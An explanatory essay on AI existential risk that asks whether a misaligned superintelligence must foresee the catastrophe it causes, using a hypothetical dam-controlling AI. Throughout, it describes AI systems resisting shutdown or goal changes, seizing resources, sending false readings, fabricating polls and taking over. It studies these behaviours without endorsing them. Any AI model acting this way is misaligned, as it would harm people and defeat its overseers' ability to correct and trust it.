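# Must a dangerous AI foresee the catastrophe it causes?

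## The story of a misaligned superintelligence and what it assumes

A misaligned superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses humans in ability and pursues something its developers did not intend. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such a system could destroy humanity, often using a story about paperclips to explain why. A company builds an AI and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI improves until it outperforms every human at every kind of thinking. It then predicts that people may switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and recognizes that it could make more from the matter in human bodies. So it kills everyone and turns the planet into paperclips.

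The story does not require the AI to hate people. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduces a short version that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave him. In it, a paperclip maximiser does not hate anyone, but people are made of atoms it can use, so leaving them alive means giving up those atoms. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the case with people who cut down a rainforest. The loggers do not want to harm the animals, but the result is still a catastrophe for the animals, though arguably a much milder one than if people had set out to torture them.

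In the usual story, the AI foresees the catastrophe it causes, meaning that when it acts, it predicts a substantial probability that everyone will die. Whether the danger depends on that assumption is less obvious than it looks, and early versions of the story do little to settle it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it transforms first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not mention there what the AI expects to happen to the inhabitants. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that a superintelligence would outperform humans on the question of "which policies would lead to which results". It seems natural to infer that an AI so good at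 prediction would also predict the end of humanity, though people dispute this inference.

### The basic terms

Bostrom's paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, including scientific invention, practical wisdom and dealing with people. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. Nor does a corporation or the scientific community, which Bostrom considered too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, requires that the AI surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones, while Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, requires this only in most domains. Here, a superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds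 human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition does not require consciousness. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, point out that the case does not assume humanlike beliefs or desires either. It depends on the AI's skill at tasks that are useful for gaining power, and they suggest that "supercapability" would be a better name.

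A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions by predicting their results and ranking those results. Its world model makes the predictions, and its goal supplies the ranking. MIRI uses a looser, behavioural definition, under which a system exhibits goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which switches plans when an opponent blocks one, plans for obstacles that have not yet appeared, and never relents out of fairness or mercy. Stockfish also shows something MIRI does not discuss, which is that a world model can be excellent where the goal requires it and contain nothing about other subjects. Stockfish may calculate the loss of a bishop many moves ahead, but its world model covers only chess positions, so it contains no estimate of whether the defeated player will give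 up chess in despair. Much of the disagreement about foresight is over whether a superintelligence's world model could likewise contain nothing about human survival.

An AI is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this happens in reinforcement learning, which means running a system on a task, scoring its performance and adjusting it to score better. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing. Designers who wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game rewarded it for points, and it learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely. In other cases the score is fine but the system still learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an AI to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them in places without monsters. Both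 systems were misaligned but harmless, whereas the AI in the paperclip story has the same sort of fault and enormous capability.

Finally, an existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A robot that knocks over a vase has made things worse, as Marklund and colleagues observe, but it has not caused a catastrophe, and even a disaster that killed millions might not be an existential one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes civilisation-scale catastrophes from existential ones. The first kind requires a mechanism with large enough effects and safeguards that fail to contain it. The second also requires the damage to be permanent, which it might not be if enough people, knowledge and institutions survive. The paper also counts autonomous misalignment as one of several pathways, alongside harmful human use, organisational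 failure and competitive deployment.

### From Wiener's machine to the 2025 book

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early version of the story in 1960, before the paperclip example. He warned that people who start a fast machine they cannot then interfere with had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a couple's wish for two hundred pounds as compensation for their son's death. Wiener was worried about machines that act quickly and follow instructions literally. A machine can do both without representing the harm that follows, so this version of the story does not require the machine to foresee that harm.

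In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good added superior intelligence to the story. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summarize his proposal in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further opportunities for improvement and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion", and it explains how the paperclip AI gets from working in a factory to a position where nobody can stop it.

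Bales and colleagues cite four writers for the modern argument, including Yudkowsky (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012, 2014). Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. The robot's only goal is to play chess well, and it resists because it predicts that it can't win games if it is turned off. This takes modest foresight about being turned off and no forecast of what will happen to humanity. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favour the same subgoals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

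In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects people to stop it, and acts on its goals once it is strong. Unlike the machine in Wiener's version of the story, this AI needs a detailed model of its makers. It has to predict what people would object to, how they would respond, and when their response would no longer matter.

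The best-known recent statement is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the book's thesis, and *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, a review by a critic who thinks extinction is unlikely, stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares mean it literally. MIRI, the institute both men belong to, makes much the same case. An AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill would treat a person in its way as an obstacle, just as it would a wall. MIRI expects human extinction by default if nobody halts development, and its research leaders put the probability above 90%.

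MIRI has, however, dropped one element of the original story, in which the paperclip AI pursues the goal its programmers specified. MIRI holds that developers are nowhere near being able to give an AI a specific goal, even a bad one, because present methods shape its goals indirectly through training and offer no reliable way to instill a chosen one. It expects instead that an AI will end up with some unrelated goal that nobody asked for. This matters for the question of foresight because the AI need not have misunderstood an order. On MIRI's account, it may fully understand what its developers want and still pursue something else.

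### Whose foresight?

Writers on AI risk often warn of unforeseen and unintended consequences, and they nearly always mean consequences that the builders failed to foresee. Readers can easily assume that the AI fails to foresee them too. For example, Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that few people would choose to destroy the world, so if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake. He meant a mistake by the builders, but out of context this can sound like a prediction that nobody, including the AI, will foresee the catastrophe. He compared the builders to the first communist revolutionaries, who expected the revolution to improve people's lives and were wrong about what would follow. A programmer who built an AI to put a favourite political system into effect could be wrong in the same way, even if the AI worked exactly as designed.

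In 2003, Bostrom likewise attributed the error to the programmers. Bales and colleagues do the same when they explain why good intentions may not be enough. Designers can rule out only the misbehaviour they can anticipate, and the old stories of King Midas and of genies show how hard it is to anticipate what a literal reading of a wish will allow.

An AI and its builders may both foresee a disaster, or only one of them may, or neither. In the paperclip story, only the AI foresees the disaster. In the boat race, no one had predicted the circling, and the program could not recognise it as a failure. A company might also release a system whose dangers it knows about, whether or not the system can predict them. Bales and colleagues give several reasons this could happen, including commercial and military competition and the kind of unconcern some people show about climate change.

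A programmer who could predict every move Stockfish makes would play chess as well as Stockfish. MIRI argues that developers likewise cannot work out beforehand which strategies a superintelligence will find, because they are not superhuman themselves. People who hold this view still claim to know roughly how things end, much as one can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting how. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that those who expect superintelligence to escape control consider it impossible to say precisely what would unfold, yet forecast an outcome incompatible with human life. The developers' inability to predict what the AI will do is therefore part of the argument for danger, but it does not imply that the AI is also unable to predict it.

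### How common the story is

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, first posted December 2025, revised September 2026) offers a rough count based on nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme that has featured many prominent AI researchers and critics. Two language models independently broke down each guest's statements about AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model compared the results with the source material and made the final decision. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting chains of argument, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

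The corpus contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers grouped chains that rely on the same causal mechanism. The largest group on either side, "Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity", has 14 chains from 12 speakers, but that is only about an eighth of the 115 chains in the pessimistic catalogue. A separate group of four chains covers hostile uprisings like those in the *Terminator* films. The host chose the podcast guests, so they are not a random sample of experts.

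The catalogue also sets out the steps of each mechanism. AI systems become vastly more capable and pursue goals out of line with human welfare. As they optimise for those goals, they often develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Because most possible goals have no place for humans, a capable enough misaligned AI competes with humanity, overrides it or displaces it. This common core of the argument does not include what the AI expects to happen to people, though the summary is condensed and individual speakers may well have said more. Koçak and colleagues do find human foresight at the centre of the debate, in the question of whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process whose failures they cannot predict.

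### Two answers

Nielsen calls the rogue superintelligence the most discussed scenario of its kind, and argues that many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they find this scenario implausible. Someone who doubts that a machine would knowingly wipe out humanity may conclude that there is nothing to fear. That conclusion holds only if an AI must foresee a catastrophe to be dangerous enough to cause it.

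One view is that a dangerous AI must foresee the catastrophe it causes. Humanity would resist its own destruction, and an AI that could not predict how its plans would affect billions of people would presumably lose to them. Some sceptics go further and use this reasoning to argue against the story of a misaligned superintelligence. One speaker in the podcast corpus called it contradictory to imagine an AI smart enough to cure cancer but too idiotic to see that the goal excludes killing everyone.

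The opposite answer is that an AI can cause a catastrophe just by competently pursuing something else. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence as a risk in which the AI's competence is fixed and its intent is "variable". The AI has to be able to make and execute plans that end in catastrophe, but it need not intend that result. This doesn't show that foresight is unnecessary, because an AI could foresee a result without intending it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". The agent in the model knows its environment and can predict what its policies will lead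 to, but its objective doesn't contain enough information about what its designers value.

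## Intending, foreseeing and failing to foresee harm

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a hydroelectric dam, and the AI releases enough water to drown the town downstream. We can't tell from the flood alone why the AI released the water or what it expected to happen. There are at least five possibilities.

The AI may have flooded the town as an end in itself, because someone gave it that goal or training did so by accident. It may instead have flooded the town as a means to another goal. For example, its goal might be to generate as much electricity as possible, and the engineers who can limit its output might have their office in the town. With the office under water, nobody could hold the AI back.

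The flood may instead have been a side effect that the AI foresaw. Its goal is again to generate electricity, and running every turbine at full power during the snowmelt sends more water down the river than the banks can hold. The AI predicts that the town will flood and goes ahead. Flooding the town doesn't help it generate electricity, but its goal gives it no reason to avoid the flood.

The AI can also lack such a forecast in two ways. It might rely on an old map showing a flood wall that the town has since demolished, so its world model gives the flood a probability of one in a million. Or its world model might cover rainfall, the reservoir, the turbines and the price of electricity, but nothing downstream of the dam. In that case it has no estimate of the flood's probability, rather than a low one, because its model doesn't represent the town.

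### Intended harm and foreseen harm

Philosophers have long distinguished harm that someone intends from harm that someone merely foresees. The best-known use of the distinction is the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, causing a death as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible even where causing it as a means to that end would be wrong. In a standard example, one bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Only the first intends the deaths, though both may kill the same number with the same certainty.

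The doctrine permits a harmful side effect only if the good is large enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm to a minimum. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even though the death would be a side effect. An AI that drowned a town's residents as a side effect of generating some extra electricity would fail the same conditions.

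The distinction can also affect whether the people in the town survive. If the flood is only a side effect, the AI has no reason to mind if they leave first, and everyone could survive. But if the AI floods the town to stop its engineers, their escape would defeat its purpose. If the engineers move their office to higher ground, the AI will look for another way to stop them.

Ordinary speech is a poor guide to which kind of harm has occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. According to the entry, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even though he does not intend or desire the harm. Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove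 of it, so observers who condemn the dam AI may be too quick to conclude that it meant to drown the town. In this report, an AI intends a harm only if the harm is its end or its means.

### A formal test of intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm into a test that applies to artificial agents. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if the insurance money were certain to arrive anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

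More generally, let *a* be the action the agent takes, *b* an alternative and *O* an outcome of *a*. The agent intends *O* if

expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b*, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*.

Expected utility is the value of the possible results to the agent, weighted by the probabilities in its own world model. When an agent acts for several reasons, the test picks out the smallest set of outcomes that would satisfy the inequality. For example, Alice might donate to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and she might need all three reasons to do it. She then intends all three outcomes, but not side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

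Suppose running the dam at full power is worth 100 units to the AI and half power is worth 60. If the town were certain to flood even at half power, the AI would still choose full power, so it does not intend the flood. In the other case, the AI releases water to get rid of the engineers, who are holding it to half power. The release wastes water worth 5 units but lets the AI run at full power afterwards, so it is worth 95, compared with 60 for keeping the gates shut. If the engineers' office were going to flood anyway, keeping the gates shut would be worth 100 and the AI would do that instead, so it does intend the flood. The flood would also count as intended if flooding the town were the AI's final goal, since the test treats ends and means alike.

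Researchers can apply a version of the test without looking inside the system, by making an outcome certain and watching whether the behaviour changes. One agent learned the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, which suggests that it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

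An agent cannot intend an effect that its model gives it no way to influence, so the dam AI whose model stops at the dam cannot have intended the flood. But an intended harm can be unlikely, and on the test used by Ward and colleagues any probability above zero is enough. An AI that releases water because it has a 2% chance of reaching the engineers' office would intend a flood that it does not expect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, observe that when an outcome is this unlikely, people tend to say that someone "hopes" for it, as with a lottery ticket. So intention does not guarantee foresight, at least if foresight means giving an outcome a substantial probability.

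Their paper also shows that a verdict about intention can depend on how finely a model divides up events. They discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only one variable for both, the person intends his death. Similarly, a model that separates the flooding of the engineers' office from their deaths could imply that the dam AI did not intend to kill them, because it needed only the office to be under water. The AI would still have predicted their deaths under either kind of model.

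One reason not to judge safety by intention alone is that a narrow definition of intent can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects, as *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns. Criminal law distinguishes direct intent, which covers what people aim at, from oblique intent, which covers the side effects of what they directly intend (Ashton, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, 2021). Someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money obliquely intends to kill the passengers. In the United States, oblique intent is roughly equivalent to committing a crime with knowledge, the second most serious level of culpability.

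Ashton also argues that oblique intent should depend on whether the plan's success would probably cause the harm, not on how likely the plan was to succeed. A superintelligence might think its plan to seize power has a one in twenty chance of working, but be sure that everyone would die if it worked. When it acts, it estimates the chance of human extinction at only about 5%, but if the plan worked, it would be odd to say that the catastrophe surprised it.

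People can be to blame for harm they did not expect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely. They would judge him by the probability he should have assigned to an accident. An AI that trusted an old map might be to blame on the same grounds. But predicting what the AI will do requires knowing the probability it actually assigns.

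### What the AI might foresee

The claim that an AI foresees a catastrophe can mean three things. The AI might predict the physical outcome, such as a town under four metres of water with no survivors. It might predict that humans would call that outcome a catastrophe. Or it might predict that humans would try to stop it.

An AI could make the first prediction without the other two if it modelled water and bodies well but had learned little about what people value. It could also predict resistance without predicting any harm. If the engineers always shut the gates when the river passes a certain mark, an AI could learn this pattern and send them false readings without knowing why the mark matters to them. Omohundro's chess robot likewise needs to foresee only that people will try to stop it.

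An AI can also predict that people will object to its actions without agreeing with them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that helps to plan a city and gives every neighbourhood the same layout. The AI believes people would agree with the plan if they knew better, but it knows that most would dislike it, so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. It foresees the objections and resistance but does not regard the result as harmful.

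### Misalignment, mistakes and trying to help

The same paper, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, defines an AI as misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers. If the AI did not know that its outputs would lead to harm its developers did not intend, the harm is a mistake. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. The paper proposes different remedies for misalignment and mistakes. It treats misuse by humans and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems, as separate areas.

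Shah and colleagues use "know" in a very broad sense, so their account of misalignment does not require foresight. For their purposes, an AI knows about a harm if it produces the harmful output for an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. The AI need not be able to state the reason. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a simple model that reads information from an AI's internal activity, to detect it. One of their examples is a system that turns down loan applicants from minority groups because some part of it responds to their minority status, though it may contain no prediction that anyone will suffer.

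An extrinsic reason comes from the AI's surroundings. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that tells a joke about death to a user who turns out to be at a funeral. This is a mistake because the joke would normally be funny and nobody has told the AI where the user is. The dam AI with the old map makes a similar mistake because it never learned that the town's flood wall was missing.

The dam AI with no town in its world model is harder to classify. It did not know that its actions would cause harm, which suggests a mistake. But its designers may have rewarded it only for generating electricity, and Shah and colleagues count a faulty reward among the intrinsic reasons, which would make the same flood a case of misalignment. They acknowledge that their areas can overlap, so the flood could be both. An AI can therefore be misaligned in their sense without foreseeing any harm.

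They consider severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already prevents most such disasters. They make exceptions for military uses and for research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so their judgement does not cover the mistakes a superintelligence might make.

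In 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different definition, which he calls intent alignment. He explained in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. This definition concerns the AI's motives and refers to neither harm nor knowledge, so an aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or predict one without realising that its user would object.

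If nobody at the company wants the town to flood, the two definitions sort the five possibilities like this:

| Role of the flood | Does the AI foresee it? | Shah and colleagues' term | Could the AI be aligned in Christiano's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | Usually | Misalignment | No |
| Means of stopping the engineers | Usually | Misalignment | No |
| Foreseen side effect | Yes | Misalignment | Only if it wrongly thinks its operators would accept the flood |
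| Tiny probability, because of an old map | No | Mistake | Yes |
| Absent from the world model | No | Mistake or misalignment, depending on the cause | Yes |

The definitions can also classify an AI differently when its beliefs are sincere but mistaken. Shah and colleagues describe a trading AI whose training rewards profit and penalises insider trading only when someone detects it. The AI may come to "honestly believe" that its conduct is legitimate, and they count this as misalignment. Christiano's definition would count the AI as aligned but badly wrong if it were trying to do what its operators want.

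### Sorting catastrophes by intent

Several taxonomies classify AI risks by whether anyone intended the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies them as intentional or unintentional, and notes that people often describe this as a distinction between misuse and accident. An AI that knowingly floods a town as a side effect of generating electricity fits neither category well.

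Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by whether an intent to kill led to the deaths and, if so, whether a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself had that intent. They don't classify them by whether anyone foresaw the deaths. In their example of unintentional extinction, a machine economy gradually gives up farming and people starve, while many accept the process as an inevitable side effect of industrial progress. A scenario also counts as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died, even if nobody foresaw deaths on that scale.

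An earlier taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell comes closer to separating the two questions. It has one category for wilful indifference and others for harms that turn out bigger or worse than expected.

### Why a low estimate and a low weight can lead to the same flood

A small calculation shows how an AI that foresees the flood and one that does not can end up doing the same thing. Suppose the AI values releasing the water at

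G − w × p × H.

G is what the AI gains, H is the size of the harm, p is the AI's harm estimate and w is its harm weight. The AI releases the water if the total is above zero. This is an illustration, and real systems may not decide this way. Let G be 10 and H be 1,000, one unit for each person in the town.

| Harm weight (w) | Harm estimate (p) | Value of releasing the water | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
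| 1 | 0.9 | −890 | Holds the water back |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | Floods the town |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Floods the town |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1 | Floods the town |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 9.999 | Floods the town |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 9 | Floods the town |

When w is zero, the AI floods the town even if it is certain that everyone will die. An AI that gives each death a weight of a hundredth of a unit still goes ahead at a probability of 0.9, because the gain is slightly larger than the harm as the AI counts it.

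A low harm estimate has the same effect. With p at one in a million, even a weight of 1,000 is too low to save the town, though a weight above 10,000 would save it. For any weight, there is some estimate low enough that the AI would still let the flood through. If p is zero, no weight is high enough, and an AI with no town in its world model behaves as if p were zero.

The formula fits the other two possibilities less neatly. If the flood is the AI's end, w is negative, because the harm counts in favour of acting. If the flood is a means, some or all of G depends on the flood.

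An AI's fear of being stopped would enter the calculation separately from any concern for the town. Suppose an AI gives no weight to the town but thinks there is a 50% chance that people will respond to the flood by shutting it down, depriving it of 50 units of future electricity. Releasing the water is then worth 10 − 25 = −15, so it holds back. If it later puts the chance at 10%, the value rises to 10 − 5 = 5 and it floods the town, still giving no weight to the residents.

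It can be hard to tell from the outside whether w or p is responsible. Ward and colleagues found this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, their behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew how. They suggest two other explanations, both consistent with the replies. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case its harm estimate, p, changed. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the mention of C-4 led it to put more weight, w, on avoiding harm and less on being helpful.

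## The classic argument, premise by premise

The argument that a superintelligence would destroy humanity has five premises:

1. People will build highly capable, goal-directed AI.
2. Its goals will probably differ from ours.
3. Most goals give an AI reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. The AI will be able to predict human resistance and defeat it.
5. An existential catastrophe will follow.

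Some of these premises require the AI to foresee something, but none of them requires it to foresee that people will die.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He uses six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI of the relevant kind, and the second is that people will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, will be much easier to build than systems that never would. The fourth is that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity,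 and the sixth is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to above 10% the following year. His argument does not require a superintelligence or a single AI that takes over alone.

### Systems that plan

Carlsmith is concerned with AI that has three properties. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It uses a world model to make and carry out plans. It also has what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that its world model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects that gaining and keeping power over people and the real world would have.

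AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A strategically aware system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could. This takes a good deal of knowledge about people. An AI with a model that good could probably also predict whether people would survive its plans, but it can seek power without ever making that prediction.

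Carlsmith expects people to build such systems mainly because they would be useful. Running a company or a research programme, for example, requires choosing actions for their results in a world full of other agents. He adds that training a general planner may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks, and that planning may emerge in a sophisticated system even if nobody asks for it. In 2021 he thought existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Developers have since put agents on the market. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) cites Anthropic's description of its coding tool Claude Code as able to work for several hours on tasks that take thousands of steps.

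Some writers have used coherence arguments to try to prove that capable systems must be goal-directed. If an agent will pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, anyone can drain its money by repeatedly offering it those swaps. These writers argue that an agent nobody can exploit in this way behaves as though it maximises expected utility, and so has goals. In 2018 Rohin Shah replied that this standard is too easy to meet. Even a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if the utility function gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. So we can't infer whether a system would want power just from the fact that it maximises expected utility. Bales and colleagues report further doubts about whether avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility.

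One argument from MIRI does not depend on coherence. MIRI claims that because plans keep going wrong, completing a long, complex task requires anticipating obstacles and persisting despite them, and that a system that does this is already goal-oriented in the sense that matters. This is a better argument, but it applies only to systems that people use for long, open-ended work.

According to Bales and colleagues, K. Eric Drexler (2019) thinks it is both possible and desirable to create advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense. Carlsmith replies with the example of a company that automates its chief executive. One system predicts how a plan will affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that score well on that prediction. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. None of these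 systems is trying to raise earnings, but together they plan how to raise them. People could make the arrangement safer by checking the work at each stage, though Carlsmith expects competition to push slow human checkers out. He also concedes that he would find it a substantial comfort if planning and strategic awareness turned out not to be especially useful.

### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis explains how an AI could foresee a catastrophe and be indifferent to it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that this skill could serve almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever.

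Bostrom draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire, but his argument does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he can predict Tuesday's agony as well as anyone.

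The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and does not show that dangerous goals are likely. Their likelihood depends on how people build AI. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* explains how ordinary training could produce a goal that nobody wanted. Suppose a developer rewards an AI for answers that seem right, but occasionally penalises a true answer by mistake. The AI could learn to answer honestly, or to give whatever answer the developer will believe. The second strategy earns as much reward when the developer is right and more when the developer is wrong, so training favours it in the long run. Karnofsky assumes that developers take no specific measures against this problem.

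MIRI offers an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people evolved a taste for sugar and fat rather than a desire to spread their genes as widely as possible. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until junk food was invented. MIRI expects AIs to acquire similarly unreliable stand-ins for the goals that developers train them on.

*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that a superintelligence would not notice that its goals were poor ones and replace them. In one thought experiment, an AI wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and someone suggests that it redesign itself to feel happiness. The AI correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but also that it would then spend resources on being happy and make fewer cubes, so it declines. Most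 people would likewise refuse a pill that made them obsessed with titanium cubes, even if they knew that they would never want to change back.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) accept that orthogonality may hold for Bostrom's kind of intelligence. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals. They argue that such an AI would seek ethical coherence and might give up its original goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many capable people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such transformation. Ben Goertzel's objection, that human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain the goals of future AIs, is harder to dismiss. If he is right, we can infer little about the superintelligences people will build from the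 fact that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Karnofsky's example is more useful here than the orthogonality thesis, since it concerns a goal that a common training method would favour.

This premise explains why an AI might predict a catastrophe and go ahead anyway, like the dam AI with a harm weight of zero, but it does not require the AI to foresee anything.

### Why different goals favour the same steps

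In 2008 Omohundro described self-preservation and resource acquisition as "drives" that advanced AI would have unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom worried that the word suggests an inner urge. He observed that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

Bostrom lists five subgoals that would help with a wide range of final goals. One is staying in operation, as with Omohundro's chess robot. Another is keeping its present goal, since a version of the AI with a different goal would work on something else. The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which would make the AI more likely to succeed. To pursue these subgoals for those reasons, an AI must predict how shutdown, retraining or extra resources would affect its chances of achieving its goal,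 but it does not have to predict how they would affect anyone else.

All five have exceptions. An AI might accept shutdown if a copy would carry on its work, or change its own goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. More intelligence is not always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain once it has stopped swimming and attached itself permanently to a rock.

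Bostrom thinks even a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to gather resources almost without limit, because doing so would take very little effort. A single self-reproducing space probe could start colonising much of the observable universe. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for the planet, or computers to work out how to run it better.

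Simple AI systems have already learned to gain control of useful objects. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned rewards for touching the objects. The hiders learned to use blocks to barricade themselves in a room, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in. The hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it away before the seekers could reach it.

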